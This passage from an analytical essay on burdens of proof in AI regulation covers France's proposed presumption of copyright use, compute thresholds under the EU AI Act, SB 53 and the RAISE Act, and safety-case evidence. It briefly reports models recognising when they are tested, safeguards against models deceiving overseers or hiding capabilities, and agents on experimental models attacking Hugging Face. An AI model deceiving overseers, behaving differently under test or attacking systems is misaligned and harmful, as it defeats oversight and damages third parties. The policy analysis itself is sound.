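The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026) would add a one-sentence article, L. 331-4-1, to France's Intellectual Property Code. A court would presume that an AI provider used a protected work once an indication "rend vraisemblable cette utilisation" (makes that use plausible). The indication would have to relate to the AI system's development, deployment or output. The provider could rebut the presumption with proof to the contrary.

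The presumption would apply only in civil cases. Copyright infringement can also be a crime in France, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that a work was used. The bill therefore avoids most of the difficulties with the presumption of innocence that arose in *Eturas*.

Many kinds of evidence could count as an indication. The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), an opinion from the body that advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, mentions a chatbot's answers, expert reports, scientific articles, providers' public statements and facts that emerge through compulsory disclosure in foreign lawsuits. A French author could therefore rely on a pirate library's catalogue that American claimants had obtained through discovery, even though she could not have demanded it in France.

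The novelist's only evidence is the subplot, which on the earlier figures makes the probability that the developer used her book about 0.31. The bill gives no number for "plausible". A judge who required a probability of only 0.25 would apply the presumption, but one who required something close to 0.5 would refuse, and the new article would hardly help the novelist.

If the judge applied the presumption, the outcome would depend on the developer's records. A developer that had kept its training data could ask for an expert to search it, and if the expert found no copy of the novel, the case would probably end. A developer that had kept only a log of the pirate sites it filtered out would have a weaker answer. A developer with no records could point to a reader's blog that described the subplot, but this would show only that the chatbot could have learned about the subplot without the book.

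It is less clear who wins if the judge is still in doubt. Requiring "proof to the contrary" suggests that the burden of persuasion moves to the developer, which would lose if doubt remained. But the Conseil d’Etat describes the presumption more mildly, as one of the usual ways judges weigh all the evidence without placing the burden absolutely on either side. A court that followed this description might treat the developer's duty as closer to a burden of production. The blog might then be enough to defeat the novelist's claim.

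The presumption covers providers of systems as well as providers of models. Suppose a company with four employees builds a reading app on another company's model, and the app recounts the subplot. The novelist could sue the app company, which never saw the training data and has no way to search it. The senators' original text named only the provider of the system. The Conseil d'État pointed out that such a provider could bring the model's developer into the case and pass the liability on, but suggested naming both so that authors could sue the developer from the start. The Senate adopted this change, but the small company would still have to pay a lawyer if the novelist sued it first.

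### Why the Conseil d'Etat approved it

On 19 March 2026 the Conseil d'Etat concluded that the bill violated neither the French constitution nor EU law. A central reason was that a court would presume only that the provider used the work, not that the use was unlawful. The bill's sponsors accepted its suggestion to replace the word "exploited" with "used". In French law "exploited" suggests the author's exclusive rights, and it overlaps with an EU concept that France cannot redefine.

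EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, and developers say it covers training. The exception requires lawful access to the work, and it does not apply if the rightsholder has opted out in an appropriate way, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Applying the exception also must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the rightsholder's interests. A French court that presumed a work was used in training would still have to decide whether these conditions were met.

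The distinction may offer little protection to a developer without records. A party that relies on an exception normally has to show that it applies. If the developer cannot tell whether it used the novel, it also cannot show that it got the text from a lawful source. The court could then presume use and reject the exception because of the same missing record. If the developer had bought the novel as an e-book and kept the receipt, it could still win the case even if the court presumed use, provided the author had not opted out.

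The Conseil d'Etat accepted that a single indication could be enough to raise the presumption, although that indication might consist of several facts taken together. It thought the procedure fair because the provider could respond with any evidence it had and ask the court to appoint an expert, who could examine the training data without revealing trade secrets to the author. This is reasonable for a developer that has its data and wants to keep it from competitors, but an expert can do much less for a developer that deleted the data.

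Under the opinion, French courts could apply the presumption regardless of where the provider was based or had trained the model, but only to harm in France. Getty's training claim in London failed because the training had happened in another country. A developer sued in France could still argue that nothing it did there infringed French copyright, because presuming that a work was used does not establish where any infringement took place.

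The senators wanted the presumption to apply to lawsuits already under way. French courts do not apply a new statutory presumption to pending cases unless the legislature says so, and the Conseil d'Etat supplied wording to do this. A developer could therefore have to prove that it did not use a book to train a model, even if it trained the model years before the bill existed.

### Two sittings that ran out of time

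The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, and the National Assembly's culture committee approved it without changes on 2 June. The full Assembly has twice failed to reach it, both times on a day when one parliamentary group set the agenda. Debate on such days ends at a fixed time, so opponents can stop a bill by prolonging the discussion.

Deputies filed more than a hundred amendments before the first of these sittings, on 11 June (Burnod 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The Socialist group put the bill on its agenda for 19 November, but it slipped to seventh place. Two days before that sitting, there was still confusion about a compromise amendment that might allow the debate to go ahead (Burnod 2026, *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d’auteur*). The culture committee adopted the amendment on 18 November, Burnod reported. Deputies from the far-right Rassemblement National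 then filed more changes, after President Macron's EPR group had also tried to slow the bill (Burnod 2026, *PPL Darcos*).

The sitting on 19 November ended before deputies could debate the bill, Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reported the next day. The Senate's unanimous vote is therefore a poor guide to the bill's chances in the Assembly.

### Can a developer prove that it did not use a book?

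Opponents argue, for example in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), that the bill would demand the impossible, because a developer would have to prove that one work was absent from billions of pieces of data. Maurel replies that developers chose their data and are responsible for being able to trace it, as companies in other industries are. He expects the bill to make them document their sources better.

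His reply is persuasive for models not yet trained, because their developers can plan for the presumption, but it does not justify applying the presumption to pending cases. The AI Act requires developers to document the type and origin of their training data and how they obtained it, but not to list every title. A developer could have followed that rule and still be unable to prove that it did not train on a particular novel.

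A developer with good records may still be unable to rebut the presumption, because the bill does not define "use". If a few quotations in book reviews count as use, the developer can't clear itself by searching its training data. Parliament could avoid this by limiting "use" to use of a substantial part of the work.

In *Amendement N°48*, the deputy Guillaume Kasbarian (2026) proposed letting providers rebut the presumption by any means, including technical, organisational or contractual evidence. The French Civil Code already allows any kind of evidence against such a presumption, so the amendment would add little to the law, though it might encourage judges to accept filtering logs or contracts with data suppliers when a full search is impossible.

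### How weak an indication can be

The bill's supporters give the most generous examples of what could count as an indication. Maurel suggests that a model's ability to produce work "in the style of" an artist could trigger the presumption, and mentions the images imitating the Japanese animation studio Ghibli that spread online in March 2025. He also mentions proof that a developer used pirate libraries and evidence that a model has memorised a text.

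A pirate library's catalogue that lists a book is much better evidence that a developer used it than a chatbot's convincing imitation of the author, because the catalogue concerns that particular work. Suppose developers used one in ten comparable novels, and a chatbot is twice as likely to imitate an author convincingly if the developer used her book. A convincing imitation then raises the probability of use from 10 per cent to only about 18 per cent. If developers used six in ten, as might be true of widely pirated bestsellers, the same imitation raises it from 60 to 75 per cent. Copyright does not protect a style as such, so a rule that accepted resemblance alone would often lead to lawsuits over something that anyone may lawfully imitate.

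The deputy Prisca Thevenot objected in *Amendement N° 2* (Thevenot, 2026) that one indication was a very low trigger for a presumption with such large effects. Her amendment would have required a body of serious and concordant indications. That would protect developers from claims based on style, but it might also remove much of the bill's value, because the Civil Code already lets judges infer a fact from serious, precise and concordant evidence. An author who could meet Thevenot's test might well win under the existing law.

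*Amendment N°AC6*, by another deputy, Éric Bothorel (2026), would have required three conditions to be met together. The work had to resemble training data that the provider had declared or that someone could identify, the system had to be able to reproduce characteristic elements of the work, and the provider had to lack documentation showing that it had excluded the work. The committee rejected the amendment. The last condition was sensible because it would have rewarded developers for keeping records. But the novelist could not have met the first without already knowing what was in the data, which is the problem the bill is meant to solve.

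Bothorel also proposed an alternative that would not shift the burden of proof. Under *Amendement N° 24* (Bothorel, 2026), a court could treat memorisation in a language model as reproduction, as the Munich court did in GEMA's case against OpenAI. This would help the writers of hit songs, but not a novelist whose book was used in training if the model cannot reproduce its text.

### Would the bill encourage opportunistic lawsuits?

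Thevenot and other critics also expect people to use the presumption tactically. Maurel answers that lawsuits are already under way and are expensive, and that rightsholders have far less money than the large AI companies. He adds that developers who know they will have to prove they did not use a work will prefer to buy licences before anyone sues.

The two parts of this answer are hard to reconcile for individual authors, because developers have little reason to fear authors for whom suing is too expensive. Suppose the novelist's claim is worth €3,000 and a lawyer costs €10,000. If the presumption raised her chance of winning from 5 to 60 per cent, the claim's expected value would rise from €150 to €1,800. She still would not sue, because that is less than the lawyer's fee.

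A society whose members had written 10,000 such novels would have an expected claim of €18 million if one pirate catalogue served as the indication for all of them. The bill would therefore give organisations a credible threat, and authors would benefit mostly through them. Honest developers that had deleted their data would also face pressure to buy licences. They might pay because they could not prove their innocence, as businesses facing Proposition 65 claims sometimes do. Unlike Proposition 65, the French bill would allow only someone with rights in the work to sue, so it would not create an industry of private enforcers who had suffered no harm.

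### The effect on French developers

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, opposes the bill on grounds of technological sovereignty, industrial competitiveness and defence, according to Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Industry representatives have also warned that some AI models could leave the French market, but they did not name any, according to Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (2026).

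Supporters can reply that the presumption would apply equally to foreign companies whose systems people use in France, but it may still affect some companies more than others. An American developer could withdraw from France and lose only a small share of its revenue, while Mistral would find it much harder to leave its home market. A large company can also spread the cost of logging and searching its data over more customers. But a French developer that kept better records than its competitors would gain an advantage in French courts. Neither side has offered figures showing which effect is larger.

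Mensch would prefer a levy that developers would pay regardless of what was in their training data. If France charged 1 per cent on €500 million of AI revenue and divided the money equally among 250,000 works, each work would receive €20 before administrative costs, even if no developer had used it.

A levy would spare the novelist a lawsuit, but someone would have to decide how to divide the money, and an author who did not want developers to use her book at any price would still have no way to stop them. The levy would end disputes over proof only if it replaced the right to sue. If authors could collect their share and also claim damages, courts would still need a rule for cases without evidence.

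The digital industry association AFNUM says the parties should negotiate instead of going to court. Rightsholders have tried this with limited success. Maurel cites OpenAI's licence with the newspaper Le Monde and Mistral's with the news agency AFP, but says such agreements hardly exist outside the press. A presumption could make developers more willing to negotiate, because their position would be worse if talks failed.

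### Whether France can act alone

Bothorel (2026) proposed deleting the article in *Amendement N°AC4*, borrowing an argument from the national council of French bar associations that the EU has already harmonised the law on AI. The Conseil d'Etat disagreed, reasoning that the AI Act leaves copyright law untouched and that the Court of Justice generally lets member states decide how people prove their claims in national courts. The Conseil also concluded that the bill contained no "technical rule" on digital services, which France would have had to notify to the European Commission in advance. A court cannot enforce such a rule against a company if the state failed to notify it.

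The Conseil d'Etat's opinion does not bind the Court of Justice. A developer could cite *Volvo and DAF Trucks* to argue that a presumption of use affects liability and is more than a rule of procedure. The Conseil also relied on *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a case about whether a vaccine had caused an illness. The Court of Justice left the standard of proof to national law in that case, but it ruled out treating causation as automatically proved whenever certain facts were present. The French presumption is easier to defend because the developer can rebut it and the judge must first find the use plausible.

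Some amendments were meant to tie the presumption more closely to EU rules. The committee rejected *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), which would have exempted any provider that met the AI Act's transparency duties. Exempting careful companies can work well in other areas, as the German law on polluting plants suggests, but under this amendment a developer could have qualified by listing a tenth of its domains, which would not show whether the novel was used in training.

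*Amendement N° AC8* (Bothorel, 2026) would have reserved the presumption for rightsholders who had opted out of text and data mining. The reason for this limit is that training on a work may be lawful if its rightsholder has not opted out. But the text and data mining exception also requires lawful access, so a developer that trained on a pirated copy could be liable to an author who never opted out, and the amendment would have denied that author the presumption.

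Kasbarian's other proposal, *Amendement N° 69* (2026), would have ruled out the presumption where the provider relied on the text and data mining exception. A court would then have to decide whether the provider had used the work lawfully before it could presume that the provider had used it at all. In a Hungarian case about a chatbot and press articles, the Court of Justice has to decide whether the exception covers training, and Maurel expected a judgment in early 2027. If the exception covers most training, a presumption of use will be much less useful to authors who have not opted out.

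### Other ways to write the rule

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling for a rebuttable presumption against providers that are not fully transparent. In the passage Maurel quotes, such a provider would be presumed, under certain conditions, to have used any relevant protected work. The presumption would cover both training and retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up documents as it answers. It would carry all the legal consequences of a copyright violation, which goes further than the French bill.

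Under this rule, the novelist would not need the subplot as evidence. A developer could avoid the presumption by publishing a full account of its training data, but a developer that kept its data secret would face the presumption even if it had never used her book. Similarly, under the EU's pay transparency rules, an employer that has not disclosed enough must prove that it did not discriminate. The resolution is not binding, and the Parliament cannot propose the law itself.

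In the United States, the proposed TRAIN Act would let copyright owners get records before they sue. Senator Peter Welch introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025.

1. The owner swears that she believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work.
2. A court clerk issues a subpoena, which is an order to produce evidence.
3. The developer hands over copies of the works or records that identify them.
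4. If the developer does not comply, a court presumes that it copied the work, and the developer can try to rebut this.

The presumption here penalises a developer for refusing to answer, so one that keeps records and hands them over never faces it. The novelist would need a sincere belief, which she has because of the subplot, and she would avoid most of the expense of American discovery. She would still have to overcome a fair use defence if the records showed that the developer had copied her book.

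California's AB 412, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to record the copyrighted works they used in training and to answer owners who asked about theirs. As introduced, the bill covered only works that the developer knew it had used. That limit could matter a great deal, because a developer that collects text in bulk may not know which novels it has. The bill would not shift the burden of proving use, but the records it required could make a shift unnecessary.

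*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a law article, addresses a gap in all these proposals. A developer can train a model on text from an older model that learned from pirated novels, and truthfully say that it never used the novels itself. The article proposes that once a court has found the older model's training unlawful, courts should presume that models derived mainly from that model are tainted too. This resembles the American presumption about patented processes, because the later developer knows how it made its model and outsiders do not.

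| Proposal | Trigger | What moves to the developer | How it can answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French bill | An indication that makes use plausible | Proof that it did not use the work | Any evidence, including a court expert's search | The Senate passed it; the full Assembly has not voted |
| European Parliament resolution | Lack of full transparency | Proof that it did not use the work | Full disclosure, or proof of non-use | Non-binding, March 2026 |
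| TRAIN Act | Failure to comply with a subpoena | Proof that it did not copy the work | Compliance, or proof that it made no copy | Introduced in the US Senate in 2024 and 2025 |
| AB 412 | Training a generative model on copyrighted works | A duty to document and to answer requests, but no presumption of use | Complete records and a reply | The California Assembly passed it in 2025; the state Senate held it over |
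| Model-lineage proposal | A ruling against an older model from which the new one mainly derives | Proof that the new model is free of the taint | An independent, lawful source of data, or a rebuilt model | Academic proposal |

These designs differ most when the developer never made a list of titles and has deleted its data. The novelist could win under the French bill if the judge found the subplot a sufficient indication, and under the Parliament's approach she could win even without that indication. The TRAIN Act is harder to apply, because a developer that truthfully replies "we have no records" has arguably complied with the subpoena. If courts accepted that reply, developers would have a reason to keep no records. If courts treated it as a refusal, developers would have to keep records, although the Act does not explicitly require this.

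AB 412 would make the missing record a separate violation, at least for works that the developer knew it had used. The novelist could complain about the missing record, but she would still have to prove that her work was used to recover damages for the copying.

The lineage proposal would help her only if the developer had built its model mainly from another one and a court had already ruled against that older model. Few cases reach a ruling. Anthropic settled with the authors who sued it, so that case gives later claimants no final judgment to rely on. Parties would also dispute what "mainly" means, because so much text on the web now comes from chatbots that almost any new model will have learned something from older ones.

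## Compute and capability thresholds: who must show that a model crossed one

Several AI laws apply only to models above a compute threshold, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Legislators are worried about what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but they chose compute as a substitute because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. The parties can disagree about how much compute went into a model and about how dangerous it is, and a law can assign the burden of proof differently for each question.

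### How the EU's presumption works

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", including a duty to assess and reduce that risk. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* set out the procedure for classifying models.

1. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total.
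2. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it.
3. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
4. If these arguments do not persuade the Commission, the model stays in the class.
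5. The Commission can also designate a model itself, for example because the provider failed to notify it or because a smaller model is just as capable. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Once a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the provider has to persuade the European Commission that the model is not dangerous, and the provider loses if doubt remains. The Commission's 2025 guidelines require the provider to argue from the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

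The two-week notification period can start when a provider learns that a planned model will pass the threshold, and the provider has to submit its arguments with the notification. On a strict reading, it would have to show that a model is harmless before training it. Large platforms face a similar rule under the gatekeeper presumption, but they already have users to count when they notify.

The presumption doesn't help the Commission if it doesn't know how much compute a developer used. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and notifies nobody. The Commission can still designate the model, but without the compute figure it has to rely on other criteria, such as test results and the number of users, and it bears the burden of proof again. A fine for failing to notify can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because reverse burdens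 are limited where fines follow, the Commission would probably have to prove that the model passed the threshold.

The European Commission has strong powers to investigate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets it demand a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors looked at. But the weights show how many parameters a model has, not how much text the developer trained it on, and the training compute depends on both.

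### Estimating compute from outside

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. An outsider would know neither the parameter count nor the token count. If she puts the parameters between 80 and 150 billion and the tokens between 10 and 25 trillion, her estimate runs from 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 2.25 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the threshold. Even if the Commission had the weights and could count exactly 100 billion parameters, it would still have to show that the developer used more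 than about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The error can be much larger for the many models that use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, an outsider who multiplies by the full number overestimates the compute fifteenfold. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. If that stage added 30 per cent, the developer in the example would have used 1.17 × 10²⁵ operations and crossed the threshold.

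Another method estimates compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run for 30 days at 40 per cent of full speed, they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, but at 30 per cent they perform only about 7.8 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of such estimates, prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because estimates from hardware typically need more assumptions.

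A developer can read its training compute from its own logs, while a regulator has to estimate it. Hay and Spier's comparison of costs therefore strongly supports placing a burden of production on the developer. A regulator could make its initial showing with an estimate whose range includes 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer below the threshold could answer with its logs at very little cost. The regulator would still need a way to check that the logs were complete.

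### Capable models that stay below the threshold

Outside estimates can also be biased. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. A regulator that trusted those estimates could have wrongly accused Anthropic of crossing a compute threshold.

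backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the figures include reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss some capable models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The AI Act accounts for such changes by letting the Commission change its threshold without new legislation.

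Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that American law should cover large developers' models above 10²⁵ FLOPs. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a draft bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He later said that the threshold was about 100 times below leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after that remark, implies that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were less than ten times above the threshold.

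Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to the future. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. But many of those models will come from the same few companies, and a law can exempt start-ups by covering only companies above a certain revenue.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would lead to notification and closer testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. This limits the harm from a wrong presumption, since a developer that crosses the threshold with a harmless model loses little more than the cost of the tests. But nobody would be required to test a dangerous model below the threshold.

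Kaplan's article mainly discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits for it and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss captures improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. It is also harder to check from outside, because measuring it requires access to the raw model, whereas a large training run leaves electricity bills and invoices with other companies.

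### The thresholds in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments made it similar to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
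| Company size for the main duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both states define a "frontier model" by the compute used to train it, whereas the EU uses compute as a rebuttable presumption about what a model can do. The states' threshold is 10²⁶ operations, however harmless or dangerous the model is. Nobody has to prove the model's capabilities, but a state that wants to penalise a developer must prove how much compute the developer used. If a developer keeps its compute secret, neither state's law presumes that it crossed the threshold.

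*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a joint report published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify what they say. This works best for companies that accept that the law covers them.

The penalties are also low for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company with the main duties. If a violation had a one in ten chance of being discovered, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, and a thorough risk assessment could easily cost more.

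### Showing danger or showing safety

When a law depends on what a model can do, the party with the burden of proof has to prove something about events that have not happened yet. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would have let the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Safety advocates argued that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

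Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a new model would help someone cause $10 billion in damage, and delaying it for more tests would cost $100 million. The expected damage is $200 million, so the delay is worthwhile. But under the ordinary civil standard, a regulator would have to show that the damage was more likely than not, and a 2 per cent chance falls far short of that. A regulator that must meet this standard will usually act too late to prevent rare disasters.

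In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the EU's July regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market on the basis of a provisional (prima facie) finding, made before full proceedings, that the provider broke the Act. The Commission still has to show some evidence, but the provider can't use the lack of complete proof to keep selling the model in the meantime.

The opposite approach is to make the developer submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon. If the model has that knowledge, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards reliably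 stop people from getting it.

The second argument can require a lot of evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards fail less than once in 10,000 dangerous requests. If it runs 300 tests and sees no failures, the results are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 per cent. To support its claim, it would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble what real attackers try. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) also reports that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes a good result weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use.

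Some developers have put a reverse burden of proof on themselves by treating doubt about a model's capabilities as a reason to add safeguards. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it added stricter safeguards when it released the model in May 2025 because it could not rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

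Such safeguards sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists. A company that sets its own burden of proof also decides whether it has met it. An outsider's grounds for challenging that decision depend on what the company promised.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated its cybersecurity risk as "High" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model, such as deceiving people or hiding what it could do, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

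OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work on long tasks without supervision). It relied on indirect tests to argue that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability.

Part of this dispute is about wording that anyone can read. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and the same rule would be reasonable for a safety framework, because the developer could have written it clearly. But courts tend to read laws that impose penalties in favour of the accused, so the ambiguity might still help OpenAI.

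The factual question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. Weak tests would help OpenAI if the Attorney General had to prove that it did, but would hurt OpenAI if the company had to prove that it did not. SB 53 does not shift the burden to the developer, so a developer gains little in this kind of dispute from testing its models more thoroughly.

SB 53 requires frameworks for frontier models, so the state might also have to prove that OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's public reply did not depend on the amount of compute, but Kaplan's figures suggest that nobody can safely assume a capable model used that much.

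The Attorney General has not announced any finding about GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes further accusations that the Midas Project made in September. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three for four kinds of risk, including loss of control. Its reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these ratings. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and said the new framework explained how its existing practices met legal requirements.

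This accusation is much easier to prove than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can see that the ratings are missing from public documents. A company that breaks a promise to publish something specific leaves evidence, which it may not do if it breaks a promise to act when a model reaches some vague level of ability. But SB 53 lets companies write their own promises, so a company that gets into trouble over a specific promise has a reason to make the next one vaguer.

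California did sue OpenAI in November over another matter, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state had already sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena for information, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, so it did not need a presumption to get evidence.

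OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Arguments for putting the burden of proof on developers usually assume that developers know what their models did, but in this case the victim knew first. By then, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Evaluators, whistleblowers and chip records

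Regulators may not need to shift the burden of proof if someone independent sees the evidence as it arises. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can request delays in publication.

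Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that its evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures, such as how the company divides its compute. An evaluator with full access to the training logs could quickly settle a dispute about a compute threshold. But these arrangements are voluntary, and a developer that has secretly crossed a threshold has good reason not to invite evaluators. If a law required embedded evaluators, a regulator could treat a refusal to admit them as evidence against the developer, much as courts draw adverse inferences from withheld documents.

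Whistleblowers can report on companies that do not invite outsiders in. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. If such an employee sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to, say, her dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. California therefore puts a heavy burden on developers to explain a dismissal, since an employer knows its own reasons, but it does not make them show how much compute they used, although they know that too. An engineer who only ran the training may fall outside SB 53's protection, though California's general whistleblower law may cover her.

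Chip records are another source of evidence, and a developer's suppliers hold some of them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every task their chips perform, including who ran it, on which model and for how many chip-hours. The purpose is to verify that a company has moved compute away from making models more capable. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could cheat the basic version, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

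That may be accurate enough to verify a general slowdown but not to catch one illegal training run. Suppose a company has a million chips like those in the earlier example and can hide 6 per cent of their work. Those 60,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about five days and 10²⁶ in about seven weeks. To enforce a threshold, an auditor needs to check for single large tasks as well as the totals.

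A regulator must also know where to look. The leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If developers can train a capable model with well under 10²⁶ operations, many more data centres are large enough to train one. backslashN calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute.

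### Amodei's proposals and the fear of entrenched incumbents

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a federal law that would require much of this evidence (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

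A developer could break the waiting period without leaving evidence outside the company. If an engineer asks a new model to improve its successor's code on day 10, only the company's logs will record it. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Outsiders can verify such promises only through evaluators or logs, so the proposed law's waiting period would mean little without its rules on embedded evaluators.

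Amodei also says that complying with the new law should not protect companies from liability for careless harm, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A mandatory risk assessment would then be useful to someone suing the developer, which would give the developer a reason to write it with a lawsuit in mind, just as American hospitals apparently cut back on electronic records when courts could demand them. A regulator would therefore have to specify what an assessment must contain.

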